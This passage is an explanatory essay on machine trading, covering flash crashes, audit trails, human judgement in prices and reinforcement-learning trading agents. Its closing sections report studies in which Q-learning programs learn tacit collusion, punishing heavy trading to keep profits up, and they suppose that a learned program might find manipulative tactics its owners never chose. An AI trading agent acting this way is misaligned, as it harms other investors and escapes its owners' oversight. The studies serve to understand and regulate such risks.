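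In *The flash crash* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the CFTC, and three co-authors examined the same minutes account by account. They used the CFTC's record of every E-mini trade and the accounts on each side, and classified the accounts by how they traded. Only 16 counted as high-frequency traders, but these did almost a third of the day's trading. Their combined position rarely exceeded 3,000 contracts, long or short, so they were not going to absorb 30,000.

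Kirilenko and his co-authors found that high-frequency firms traded in the same way during the crash as on the previous three days. Their presentation, also called *The Flash Crash*, concludes that these firms did not cause the crash, and that other short-term traders held the surplus contracts only after a "massive price concession". This is good evidence against the idea that the fast programs malfunctioned. But programs can make a crash worse while trading as usual, and those that sold quickly when their holdings grew did add to the selling pressure.

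In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing the E-mini market and contributing to the crash of 6 May 2010. They said his program had kept about $200 million of sell orders in the book for much of that day, moving them whenever the price moved so that they would rarely be filled. At times these made up more than a fifth of all sell orders. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, but his plea didn't settle whether he had caused the crash.

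Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. They used every change to the E-mini order book recorded in the exchange's millisecond data, not just completed trades. Sell orders piled up in the hour before the crash, but only well away from the current price. On the sample days they studied, imbalances that deep in the book had little or no effect on later prices. Sarao had also used similar tactics on many other days, and no crash followed.

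Aldrich and colleagues caution that no one can prove Sarao's orders were necessary for the crash. Doing so would require rerunning the afternoon without them, but researchers don't have the trading programs' code and can't recreate the human traders' decisions. For the same reason, no one can now rule out that some program left the market in response to orders deep in the order book.

The cause of the recovery is also disputed. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the market later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to mark the trades as late. Prices turned up almost immediately, shortly after CME's pause. Traders may have come back because of the pause, because they could trust the data again, or both. Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

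The Sarao case is better evidence of how regulators searched for misconduct than of how well machine trading conceals it. CME reviewed more than 3 million messages from the hour around the crash and reported that it had so far found no improper trading. The records that incriminated Sarao existed all along, but investigators looked for the pattern only after another trader spotted it in market data and tipped them off.

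Borch shows that people also disagree about what the crash was. The writer Michael Lewis presented it as an exceptional event, comparable to the 1929 crash. Didier Sornette and Susanne von der Becke, in *Crashes and high frequency trading*, treated it as a sign of a more general weakness in fast markets. Like Eisenpress, they mentioned the trillion dollars lost and left out the recovery. A New York trader Borch interviewed preferred to talk about the "Flash Recovery". Borch argues that the crash attracted so much attention partly because it matched old fears of technology and of herds.

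He also found little evidence of lasting economic damage. The head of the SEC suggested that individual investors might have lost more than $200 million through stop-loss orders, but this was a hypothetical calculation. In a survey of 380 financial advisers, most reported minimal effects. These findings are a reason to doubt the more dramatic accounts, though officials limited some of the damage by cancelling the worst trades.

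### The Treasury market in 2014

Something similar happened on 15 October 2014 in US government bonds, probably the most important market in the world. Weak retail sales figures came out at 8:30 a.m., and the yield on ten-year bonds fell as investors bought them. Then, between 9:33 and 9:45, the yield fell another 0.16 percentage points and climbed back with no news to explain it, which was an extraordinary move for such a large market.

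Five US agencies published a joint staff report nine months later but named no single cause. They found that offers to trade had declined beforehand. Many investors had also recently bet on higher yields, and some of them may have rushed to buy back bonds as yields fell. Banks that made markets widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or pulled back. Automated trading firms kept trading and accounted for more than half of the activity, though some of their trades were between programs belonging to the same firm.

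Officials also had no routine record of who traded Treasury bonds, so they had to collect data from trading platforms after the event. Brokers began reporting these trades to FINRA only in 2017. But even complete records might not have identified a single cause, because several causes could each have made a fall a little more likely.

### Thousands of smaller crashes

The events of 2010 and 2014 lasted several minutes. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012, revised journal version 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for much shorter events. They counted cases in which a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all in less than a second and a half. They found 18,520, which Borch calculates is about 14 per trading day. That is too frequent for the usual meaning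 of "black swan", a rare and extreme surprise.

Johnson and colleagues compared the events with human reaction times to judge whether people could have taken part. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. The sizes of events lasting more than a second fitted a power law, in which bigger moves get rarer at a steady rate. Price changes over hours and days follow the same pattern. When the researchers included shorter events, the pattern broke down at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. Short events were also far more common. The researchers inferred that the market switches to an "all-machine phase" below these durations.

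Their explanation treats the market as an ecology, an idea that Doyne Farmer and Spyros Skouras developed for the UK's Foresight project. Trading strategies resemble species that live off one another, since snipers, for example, profit at the expense of market makers. A strategy's success depends on how many others are using it, so a firm that tests its program on past prices can't find out what will happen when rivals run something similar.

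In Johnson and colleagues' model, each trader watches the last few price moves and picks a strategy that has recently worked. If traders watch m moves, there are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. With 100 traders watching only three moves, there are 16 strategies, or about six traders for each, so crowds of traders buy or sell together. With nine moves there are 1,024 strategies, so traders rarely share one and their orders mostly cancel out. Quadrupling the number of traders makes the typical price swing about four times as big when they watch three moves, but only about twice as big when they watch nine.

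Johnson and colleagues assume that very fast programs must be simple and have short memories, which puts machines in the crowded market. This is plausible, but they didn't observe it. Their data included prices but not the traders' identities, which they say may be needed to test other explanations. They also found that the ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and suggested a link with the 2008 crisis. A simpler explanation is that bank shares were extremely volatile at that time, and a fixed threshold of 0.8 per cent catches more moves in a volatile share.

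An event's speed doesn't show who started it either. Suppose a person decides over lunch to sell 50,000 shares and clicks once. If the order book contains few offers to buy, the exchange can match the order against all of them in a few milliseconds, and the price will drop by 1 per cent. A person caused that fall, even though nobody could have reacted during it. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) reports that a single large order set off 60 per cent of such events in 2007 and 2008. Other researchers have blamed a type of order that lets a trader sweep through one exchange without waiting for better prices on another.

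Henrichs and colleagues also examined 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two later years, and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. However, 444 of the 2021 events took place in American Airlines shares on one day, when traders who had bet against the shares rushed to buy them back. The spread tended to widen before an event. The biggest jumps usually followed small amounts of trading, and events clustered around the open and the close, when traders cancel many orders. These patterns suggest a thin order book. They think it doesn't matter whether a high-frequency trader, another program or a person caused the gaps, because any of them can cancel an order.

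This seriously weakens the case for a separate machine-only regime, although Henrichs and colleagues lacked the full order book and don't rule out other mechanisms. People may have set off many of these events, but nobody can intervene in one that is over in 25 milliseconds. There are also too many to explain individually. Two agencies needed almost five months to explain one crash, and these events happened 14 times a day. Most were too small to deserve an explanation, but someone still has to decide which ones to explain.

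### Could anyone have predicted it?

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that there was a warning sign before the 2010 crash. Their indicator, VPIN, measures how one-sided trading has become. When nearly everyone is selling, market makers are probably losing money and may be about to leave. VPIN for the E-mini was unusually high in the hours before the crash. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this, finding that VPIN peaked after the crash and added nothing to forecasts once they accounted for trading volume and existing price volatility.

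Johnson and colleagues proposed going further and preventing a small crash by adding a few traders with opposite strategies just before it began. They showed this only in their model, where, unlike a supervisor watching a real market, they could see every strategy.

Regulators took a less ambitious approach and set limits in advance. By June 2010, more than three months before the final report, the SEC had approved trading pauses for individual shares whose price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. It banned stub quotes later that year. Regulators could therefore repair some of the market's faults without agreement on what had caused the crash, which supports the tool reading. The effects of the repairs were harder to predict. On 24 August 2015, a newer version of the pauses triggered almost 1,300 halts across 471 shares and funds. Traders then struggled to price funds whose underlying shares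 were not trading, which probably made the morning more chaotic.

### A record of every order

The SEC's main response to the difficulty of reconstructing trading was the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which it ordered in 2012. Brokers and exchanges report every order in US shares and share options, along with each change, cancellation and trade. SEC staff can follow an order from the broker that received it through every venue it reached, and a code for each customer lets them connect orders placed through different brokers. Reporting began in 2020.

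An investigator with the CAT could find a pattern like Sarao's in shares much more quickly than before. But the CAT doesn't cover Treasury bonds or futures, where the 2010 crash began. Brokers' clocks may also differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds. The London races that Aquilina and colleagues measured were decided by far smaller margins, and in races that close, two brokers' records can't reliably show which of them acted first. A record of orders also doesn't include the program's code or its owner's purpose.

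The system's future is uncertain, mainly because of its cost and worries about privacy. Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* (2026) reports that its annual cost rose from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for sharing that cost, after a challenge by Citadel Securities and a brokers' association. Brokers no longer have to report customers' names, addresses or years of birth. In March 2026 the SEC shortened the time the system must keep data and reduced the processing it must do, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

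The following month, the SEC opened a general review and asked, among other things, whether to "eliminate the CAT in favor of developing a different audit trail" (quoted by Katten). In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, the trade association SIFMA calls for the SEC to run the system itself and pay for it from its own budget, rather than simply abolish it.

There are reasonable objections to keeping a huge database about investors, and $248 million is a lot to spend on one. But Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the speed race costs share investors worldwide about twenty times as much each year. If the United States lets its record of trading deteriorate, officials will understand less about the market because of a decision about money and privacy, not because machines have become impossible to trace. That would still be a loss of human oversight, and it might fit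 the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, since some of the firms being observed helped bring it about.

### Were markets easier to understand before machines?

People already struggled to explain crashes when other people did the trading.

| Event | Main move | Recovery | Who traded | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, 28 May 1962 | Dow Jones index fell 5.7% in a day | Three days | People | No single cause |
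| US shares, 19 October 1987 | Dow fell 22.6% in a day | More than a year | Mostly people, some following programs | Rule-based selling by a few institutions |
| US shares and futures, 6 May 2010 | Main indices fell 5–6% in minutes | Under half an hour | Mostly programs | Large automated sale in a thin market |
| US Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014 | Ten-year yield fell 0.16 points | Within 12 minutes | Mostly programs | No single cause |

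The market's fall in May 1962 resembles the flash crash in several ways. There was no obvious news, prices dropped steeply, and by the end of the week the Dow was back above where it had started. The ticker, a machine that printed each trade on paper tape, ran more than an hour late on the worst afternoon, so investors around the country were selling based on old prices. Some of the human market makers on the floor also sold as prices fell. The SEC studied the episode at length but couldn't isolate a cause, and described a complicated mixture of motives and pressures, much as officials would in 2014.

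Machines played a larger part in the 1987 crash. Some pension funds had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy that sold index futures as prices fell in order to limit losses. Computers calculated how much to sell, and people generally placed the orders. Each round of selling pushed prices down, which led to more selling. A presidential commission gave this selling a central role in the crash, but Borch cites a count by the economist Richard Roll in which 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20 per cent. Most of those countries had little portfolio insurance, so it can hardly explain the whole crash. The ticker was again running hours late, and some dealers stopped answering their telephones.

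These cases suggest that crashes are hard to explain mostly because thousands of traders react to one another, whether or not those traders are machines. People's loss of control during a crash is much more clearly due to machines. In 1962 a broker had all afternoon to telephone clients, check a rumour or decide to buy, even if he was working from an old price. In 2010 the fall that set off CME's pause took half a second, and only another machine could respond in time.

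Machines have probably also made it easier to reconstruct what happened. An exchange's computer can store an order that its sender withdraws after a few milliseconds, and Aldrich and colleagues could examine Sarao's market six years later because CME had kept such records. In 1962, a floor broker could shout an offer, frighten the people around him and take it back, and the SEC would have had only their memories as evidence.

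## Do prices still depend on human judgement?

People may still determine what shares are worth over months and years, even if nobody can follow a market second by second. This matters for implicit alignment, which depends on a system's need for people. Trading needs far less human labour than in 1962, but if good prices still depend on human judgement, removing people should make the market worse in ways that somebody notices and has a reason to correct.

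Prices affect people who never trade. Suppose a company's shares are worth £10 each but trade at £12, because nobody has noticed that its main product is failing. If the company issues 10 million new shares, it raises £120 million for shares worth £100 million. The buyers, perhaps pension funds, lose £20 million, and a failing company gets money that a better one could have used. Somebody has to study the product to correct this mistake. Once they have, it matters little whether the price adjusts in a microsecond or an hour.

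### Who pays for research?

Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that share prices cannot fully reflect all available information if that information costs money. Many economists in the 1970s had held that prices do reflect all of it. If they did, an investor who paid for research would learn nothing that the price had not already revealed for free, so nobody would pay. But if nobody did any research, the price would contain none of it, and the first investor to do some could make a profit. Neither situation can last, so prices must stay inaccurate enough for investors to earn back what they spend on research.

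In their model, a share's return has two parts. Traders can discover one part by paying a cost, c, and nobody can know the other part in advance. Some traders pay, while others only watch the price. The watchers can't read it perfectly, because the supply of shares also varies at random, and a high price may mean good news or just a shortage of shares. Traders switch between the two groups until both do equally well. At that point, the price fails to reveal this fraction of the variation in the discoverable part:

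(e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the discoverable part divided by the variance of the unknowable part. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, the price leaves out about 11 per cent of what research could reveal. If the cost of research doubles, the price leaves out about 22 per cent.

The amount of random variation in supply does not appear in the formula, because more variation makes informed buying harder to spot, which attracts more researchers, and the two effects cancel out exactly. So in this model, making orders easier to read would reduce the number of researchers without making prices less informative. But everyone in the model trades once, at a single price. A real fund buys over hours or days, and faster traders can take part of its profit along the way, which has much the same effect as raising the cost of research.

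Suppose a fund spends $50,000 on research and finds that a share trading at $20 is worth $21. If it can buy 100,000 shares at $20, it gains $100,000 when the price reaches $21, or $50,000 after paying for the research. But if trading programs detect steady buying that suggests an informed buyer, they may push the price to $21 after the fund has bought only 40,000 shares. The fund then gains $40,000, which is $10,000 less than it spent on the research.

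In this case the price reached the right level sooner, so the market looks more efficient. But a fund that expects to lose $10,000 won't do the research next time, so there will be no buying for the programs to detect. The share will stay at $20 until the company publishes its results. The programs can't correct the price on their own, because they detected the mistake only through the fund's orders.

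Whether research is profitable depends on the size of the pricing mistake and on how well the fund hides its trades. If the share were worth $22, buying 40,000 shares would earn $80,000, still more than the research cost, so early detection discourages research into small mistakes first. A good execution algorithm might also let the fund buy 60,000 shares before anyone noticed, for a profit of $10,000. Algorithms can therefore either discourage or encourage research, and theory alone can't establish whether they reduce it overall.

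### Do algorithms discourage research?

Nobody can directly observe how much research investors do, but price movements before earnings announcements offer an indirect test. Suppose a share rises from $100 to $110 over a month that ends with an announcement of good profits. If it had reached $104 before the announcement, investors had worked out some of the news early, but if it was still at $100, they had worked out none.

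Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, applied a measure of this kind to 54,879 stock-quarters, each covering one company's shares for three months. Prices contained 9 to 13 per cent less information before scheduled announcements for each additional standard deviation of algorithmic trading. If the amounts of algorithmic trading follow a bell curve, a share one standard deviation above the average has more of it than roughly five in six others. In the example, the early rise would shrink from $4 to about $3.50 or $3.60. The effect appeared up to a month before the announcement.

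This is what one would expect if algorithms made research less profitable, though the loss is modest and the announcement soon makes up for it. A more worrying possibility is that investors also do less research into questions that no announcement will settle, such as whether a company's strategy will work in ten years. A measure based on next month's earnings can't detect that. Fewer leaks could also explain part of the result, since leaks move prices before announcements too, and that would be a good thing.

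Shares that attract algorithms may differ from other shares in ways that also affect how much investors research them. An SEC trial helps with this problem. In October 2016, the SEC raised the smallest price step from one cent to five for a randomly chosen group of smaller companies' shares. Algorithmic trading in those shares fell, their prices before earnings announcements anticipated the results better, and investors looked up more of the companies' filings. Random selection makes this good evidence of cause, but a five-cent step changes more than the number of algorithms, since it also makes many small trades more expensive for investors.

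The share prices of large US companies have become better at predicting profits over several decades, so algorithms have not destroyed research. But a lot of news still comes as a surprise. *Warp Speed Price Moves* (Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev, 2024) found that a company's share price almost always jumps when it announces its earnings, which usually happens outside normal trading hours. A jump shows that traders absorb published news very quickly and that they had not worked out all of it beforehand, although some of it may have been impossible to know.

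### What do fast traders know?

The best-known evidence that fast traders improve prices comes from *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013; journal version 2014). The study used data on 120 shares from 2008 and 2009, in which Nasdaq, a US exchange, had marked the trades of 26 high-frequency firms. These firms accounted for about 42 per cent of trading in large companies' shares and 18 per cent in small ones.

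Their statistical model divides each price into a lasting part and a temporary error. If a pension fund's large sale pushes a share from $50.00 to $49.90 without any news, and the price soon recovers, the 10-cent drop was an error. The high-frequency firms tended to buy before lasting rises and sell before lasting falls, and they traded against the errors. In large companies' shares, each unexpected $10,000 of net buying by these firms was associated with a lasting rise of 0.21 basis points, or about a tenth of a cent on a $50 share. The pattern also held on the most volatile days.

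This is useful to anyone trading at that moment, but the firms' orders predicted price changes for only three or four seconds. The researchers also fitted the model to each share separately for each day, so a change counted as "lasting" only by the standards of a single day's trading. The results can't show whether $50 was a sensible price for the company.

The firms' information also required no study of any company. Their trading followed economic announcements, movements in the whole market and imbalances in the order book. Brogaard and colleagues cite Nicholas Hirschey's finding that when high-frequency firms bought or sold aggressively in one second, other traders tended to do the same afterwards. That is consistent with programs anticipating a fund's orders, as in the $20 share example.

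However, the average amount at stake seems small. Brogaard and colleagues estimated that high-frequency firms earned about 43 cents for every $10,000 they traded, after exchange fees. On a $2 million purchase like the one in the example, that would be $86, compared with the $60,000 that the fund missed. Losses may be much bigger on the few orders that reveal valuable research, and other traders may also profit by following the price up. But most orders can't be losing close to $60,000 to high-frequency firms, so the example is an unusually bad case.

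Algorithms have also made trading cheaper. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to update its best prices automatically, which had previously required a person. It made the change for different shares at different times. *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used those differences to separate the effect of algorithms from other changes in the market, and found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, particularly for large companies. If a spread narrows from 4 cents to 2, a fund that buys 100,000 shares saves about $1,000.

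Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld also found that market makers lost less to better-informed traders. Prices adjusted more through market makers changing their offers and less through trades against outdated ones. If the better-informed traders had profited by reading public news a little faster, savers have no reason to mind that those profits shrank. But if they had paid for research, smaller profits mean that less research is worth doing. This result can therefore be a benefit of automation in terms of trading costs but a warning under Grossman and Stiglitz's argument.

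### When the trading floor closed

It is usually hard to measure what people add to markets because the old human markets no longer exist for comparison. The New York Stock Exchange created a comparison by accident when it closed its trading floor in March 2020 and began to reopen it on 26 May. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020) reports that about 80 per cent of the exchange's volume was electronic before the closure.

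Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange with similar shares listed on Nasdaq, which has no floor. The floor closed on the day US shares reached their lowest point of the pandemic, so comparing prices before and after could not separate the effect of the closure from that of the panic. If pricing errors had risen by 54 per cent in New York Stock Exchange shares and by 50 per cent in Nasdaq shares, for example, the researchers would attribute the difference to the closure and the rest to the panic. This works only if pricing errors in the two groups would have changed similarly had the floor stayed open. Nasdaq lists more technology companies, which the pandemic affected differently, so the shares must be closely matched.

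They found that spreads widened and pricing errors grew relative to the Nasdaq shares. The University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works, reported that pricing errors increased by 2 to 6 per cent. At that rate, a $5 error on a $10,000 trade would rise to between $5.10 and $5.30. An individual investor would not notice the difference, but it would add up across a large market.

An earlier version of the study, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found the strongest effects around the opening and closing auctions. One unusual order can matter a great deal in an auction because all the orders trade at a single price. Suppose a broker has to sell 500,000 shares at the close. On the floor, she can ask a few people whether they know of a buyer before she commits to an order that every program can see. According to Roesch, this helps because people on the floor pass on information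 that electronic systems don't carry, and because clients can give brokers some freedom to use their judgement.

The exchange's rules kept people involved when prices moved unusually far. Each share has a designated market maker, a firm responsible for keeping trading in it orderly. The SEC explains that this firm could normally set an opening price electronically only if the price moved by no more than 4 per cent, or 8 per cent in volatile conditions. The limits at the close ranged from 2 to 5 per cent. During the pandemic the exchange loosened them, at one point to 10 per cent. In *Trading Loses ‘Color’* (Flanagan, 2020), an executive of the exchange said that people could step in when an algorithm could not open a stock.

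The closure did not remove human judgement altogether, however. NYSE said that designated market makers and many floor brokers kept working remotely. They lost face-to-face contact, but the brokers also lost special order types that had given them more flexibility at the close, which may have caused some of the damage. Ringgenberg and colleagues examined this by comparing two partial reopenings with different features, and concluded that personal contact carries valuable information that algorithms lack. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a few unusual weeks, when many people were also working from home for the first time.

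NYSE published its own comparison of each opening price with the average price over the next five minutes, and of each closing price with the average over the previous two minutes. The exchange, which had an obvious commercial interest in the result, reported that the gaps had grown since the floor closed but remained smaller than on electronic exchanges without designated market makers.

These results offer only weak support for implicit alignment. The exchange brought people back, perhaps partly because they improved its auctions. But an accuracy gain of a few per cent would not protect many jobs if the floor became expensive to run, and Nasdaq built a successful exchange without a trading floor.

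### People and programs in the laboratory

Corgnet and colleagues could control who took part in their markets, which no exchange can do. They ran 600 markets of 100 seconds each with 220 people at Chapman University in California. Each market had eight traders, and in some markets one of the two programs replaced the largest trader.

Each share was worth either 20 or 80 units of experimental money, and some traders received an extra 10 for each share they held at the end. Once the news revealed that a share was worth 80, any price between 80 and 90 was efficient, because a seller who valued the share at 80 and a buyer who valued it at 90 could both accept it.

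| Result | People only | With a program that accepts offers | With a program that posts offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades at efficient prices | 51% | About 65% | About 75% |
| Price volatility | Baseline | About 47% lower | About 64% lower |
| Earnings of the other seven traders, all human | Baseline | About 2% lower | No significant change |

The earnings in the table include the cash and shares that traders started with, so 2 per cent is a larger loss than it appears. Prices improved with both programs, although the average human trader gained from neither. Much of the research on real markets could miss a result like this, because researchers can't observe what each trade was worth to the people involved and generally have to judge success by spreads, volatility and accurate prices.

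Removing a person made prices more accurate here, which seems to contradict the trading-floor study, but the tasks were different. In the laboratory, everyone received the same news at the same moment, and the program's advantage was that it reacted instantly and made no mistakes. The people on the floor may have known things that no announcement contained. Neither study tests whether investors would pay for research, because the laboratory news cost nothing and the floor closed too briefly to change how funds employ analysts.

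When only people traded, those with high scores on a short reasoning test earned 15 per cent more at the median than those with low scores. With a program in the market, the gap shrank to 6 per cent. Low scorers did better with the program because more accurate prices gave them fewer chances to make expensive mistakes. That is good for unsophisticated investors, but in a market where information costs money, a smaller reward for skill would give people less reason to acquire it.

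### Which judgements still move prices?

Over milliseconds and seconds, share prices mostly reflect programs reacting to public news and to one another, but over months and years they depend much more on decisions people make outside the order book.

The biggest of these decisions are often about asset allocation, the division of money between shares, bonds and other investments. If the trustees of a £2 billion pension fund move 5 per cent of it from shares to bonds, the fund sells £100 million of shares. When many trustees make the same decision, share prices can fall for months, however efficiently the programs trade.

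Decisions inside companies matter even more in the long run. A share's value depends on what the company's managers build, what its workers produce and what customers buy. A trading program can raise the price of a drug company's shares for a few seconds, but over years the price depends on whether the drug works. As long as people run companies and buy their products, share prices will depend on human choices, even if no person trades shares.

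People also write the rules that index funds follow. A committee at S&P Dow Jones Indices chooses the members of the S&P 500. On 16 November 2020 it announced that the car maker Tesla would join the index, and Tesla's shares rose by about 8 per cent the next day, although nothing about its cars had changed. Funds that track the index would have to buy the shares at almost any price. Index funds also show that investors can give up judging individual companies even when fast machines put no pressure on them to do so. These investors save the cost of research by relying on others to do it.

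Research is the least secure of these human roles. Hendershott (2011), in *High frequency trading and price efficiency*, a review for the UK's Foresight project, observes that technology usually replaces the most repetitive human work first. Quoting prices was much more repetitive than judging whether a company's managers are honest or whether its new product will sell, which helps to explain why portfolio managers have outlasted most floor traders. But Grossman and Stiglitz's argument holds as long as somebody can recover the cost of research, whether or not a human does it. If programs could do the same research for $5,000 instead of $50,000, prices might become more informative while human analysts lost their jobs. The need for human thought would then have protected people only until a cheaper substitute arrived, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument predicts.

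### Can people interpret and influence prices?

A portfolio manager who sees a share fall by 6 per cent after an earnings announcement can read the company's report and decide whether the fall makes sense. If the share drifts down by 2 per cent in an afternoon without news, she may be unable to tell whether somebody has learned something or a fund needs cash. Investors have always had this problem, and uninformed traders face it in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, which does not include algorithms. Algorithms can make it worse, for instance when many of them crowd into the same strategy.

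An investor who thinks a price is too low can buy, which helps to correct it. Her influence depends on how long her knowledge stays valuable. If she has worked out next week's earnings, she must buy within days, and programs that detect her orders can take much of the gain. If she believes a company will double its profits over ten years, she can buy slowly and lose little when the price moves a few cents against her. Fast trading therefore weakens human influence most in the weeks before an announcement, the period in which Weller found his effect, and much less over the decades for which most people save.

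If investors did too little research, the market would still appear to work. Exchanges would still match orders, and high-frequency firms, whose information is useful for only seconds, could earn about as much when a price was 5 per cent too high as when it was accurate. Savers and companies would lose money, but each would lose so little that few would notice. Implicit alignment is weak in such a case because the businesses that run the trading have little reason to pay for the human work that makes prices useful.

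The SEC's trial suggests that regulators can influence how much research investors do by changing the smallest price step. They can also require companies to publish more information, so that investors have less to discover themselves. But the SEC let the trial end in 2018, and in 2024 it voted to allow half-cent steps for many heavily traded shares, mainly to reduce trading costs. The trial covered the shares of smaller companies, so this change may not harm research. If it does, officials will have to decide how much price accuracy to give up for cheaper trading, and they can change the step again.

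## What changes when trading systems learn their own strategies?

Knight's programmers wrote the code that ruined the firm, and Michael Coscia told a programmer what kind of decoy orders he wanted. In both cases investigators could find a person who had chosen what the program did. Finding such a person is harder with a learning agent, a trading program that develops its strategy by trial and error or from data instead of following rules a person wrote. It may do something that nobody at the firm asked for or thought of.

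Suppose a firm wants a program to make a market in a share by quoting prices at which it will buy and sell. A programmer could write a rule, such as lowering both prices by a penny whenever the firm holds more than 5,000 shares. Or staff could specify a reward, say profit minus a penalty for holding too many shares, and let the program try different prices until it finds ones that score well. It might arrive at the same rule. It might also find that a burst of small orders makes a rival's program move its prices in a direction that benefits the firm. The program would have found that tactic through training, without staff choosing it, although they chose the reward, the data, the limits and when to stop training.

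When a trading program learns its own strategy, the case for seeing it as a tool weakens in only one respect. Its owners no longer choose how it makes money, and they may find out how only by watching it trade. They still decide that it should make money, and they can still switch it off.

Even a trading program's goal can become unclear, as Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, points out in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). When a firm can't write down exactly what it wants, staff can train a program by repeatedly picking the better of two actions it proposes. The program ends up with a reward shaped by all those choices, and nobody knows exactly what that reward is.

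Hall still holds managers responsible for any harm that results from using a complex program instead of a simpler one. By that argument, managers should answer for learned strategies, although fault may be difficult to prove when nobody intended the conduct. Holding managers responsible also doesn't help them predict what a program will do.

### How a program learns by trial and error

Much of the research uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its own actions. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can distinguish and a column for each action it can take. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the profit that will follow from taking that action in that situation, including later profits. After each action, the program updates one cell:

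new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × (π + ρ × best Q in s′)

Here s is the program's situation, x is the action it took, π is the immediate profit, and s′ is the next situation. "Best Q in s′" is the highest estimate in the row for s′, so it stands for the estimated profit if the program acts well from then on. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future profits count, and α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one new experience moves the estimate.

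Suppose the old estimate is £1,000, the program has just earned £80, and the best estimate in the new row is also £1,000. If ρ is 0.95, the new experience gives a value of £80 + 0.95 × £1,000, or £1,030. If α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × £1,000 + 0.1 × £1,030, or £1,003.

Most of the time, the program takes the action with the highest estimate, which researchers call exploitation. Sometimes it takes a random action instead, which they call exploration. Exploration can reveal that an action with a poor estimate is a good one, and programmers usually reduce it as training goes on. The final strategy is to take the action with the highest estimate in each row when training ends, so programmers don't write rules for when to buy heavily and when to hold back.

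### Collusion without an agreement

In 2020, researchers showed that Q-learning programs setting prices for rival sellers could learn to keep prices above the competitive level, as *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) recounts. Sellers can see each other's prices, but traders can't normally see who sent which order. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) asked whether trading programs could learn to collude without that information.

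One study simulated a market with two Q-learning programs that cannot communicate. In each round, the programs see only the value of a new asset and the previous round's value and price, and each places an order. Traders who know nothing about the asset also place random orders. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets a price. Other investors then trade in response to the price but not to the asset's value. At the end of the round, the asset pays what it is worth.

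A made-up example based on the model's formulas shows why two traders would gain by holding back. Suppose assets of this kind are worth £10 on average, but both traders know this one is worth £11.20, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by 10p.

| | Each trader buys | Price | Each trader earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 4,000 | £10.80 | £1,600 |
| They act as a cartel | 3,000 | £10.60 | £1,800 |
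| One cheats on the cartel | 4,000 and 3,000 | £10.70 | £2,000 and £1,500 |

Both do better as a cartel than as competitors, but each can do even better by cheating. Everyone else gets a less accurate price, because £10.60 is further from the asset's true value than £10.80.

In the simulations, the programs learned to trade less aggressively. When there was little random trading, their profits averaged about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level across 1,000 runs. In the example, each would earn £1,750, roughly a tenth more than by competing.

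They kept this up by punishing heavy trading. The previous price roughly shows each program how heavily both traded. If the last asset was worth £11.20 and its price reached only £10.60, both must have held back, and both hold back again. If the price went noticeably higher, both trade heavily in the next round, which costs them money. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and it can make cheating unprofitable even though neither program can identify a cheat.

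Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by interfering with two programs that had finished training. They first added an unexpected order that moved the price. When this order was about 0.25 per cent of the size of a program's usual order, the programs did not change their behaviour. When it was 2.5 per cent or more, both traded heavily in the next round, and they traded about as much after a 2.5 per cent order as after a 15 per cent one. The researchers also forced one program to trade more heavily for a single round, and again both traded heavily in the next. Finally, they hid the previous price from the programs, and the extra profits disappeared. This last result is the most convincing because it shows that the extra profits depended on watching the price, not just on a general habit of caution.

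The programs learned to hold back without reasoning about each other. Early in training, when both act mostly at random, heavy trading gets high profit estimates because it does well against a random rival. As random actions become less frequent, both programs trade heavily at once, their profits shrink and those estimates fall. Through the remaining random actions, they then find that holding back earns more after a moderate price move. Once both hold back after such a move, the next move is also moderate, so the situation repeats and the estimates for holding back keep rising. After a large price move, heavy trading still has the highest estimate, and this works as a punishment although nobody designed it as one.

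### Collusion by mistake

Punishment fails when random orders drive most of the price movement, because a program can then infer little about its rival from a high price. The programs still earned more than competing traders would, this time because of a bias in how they learned.

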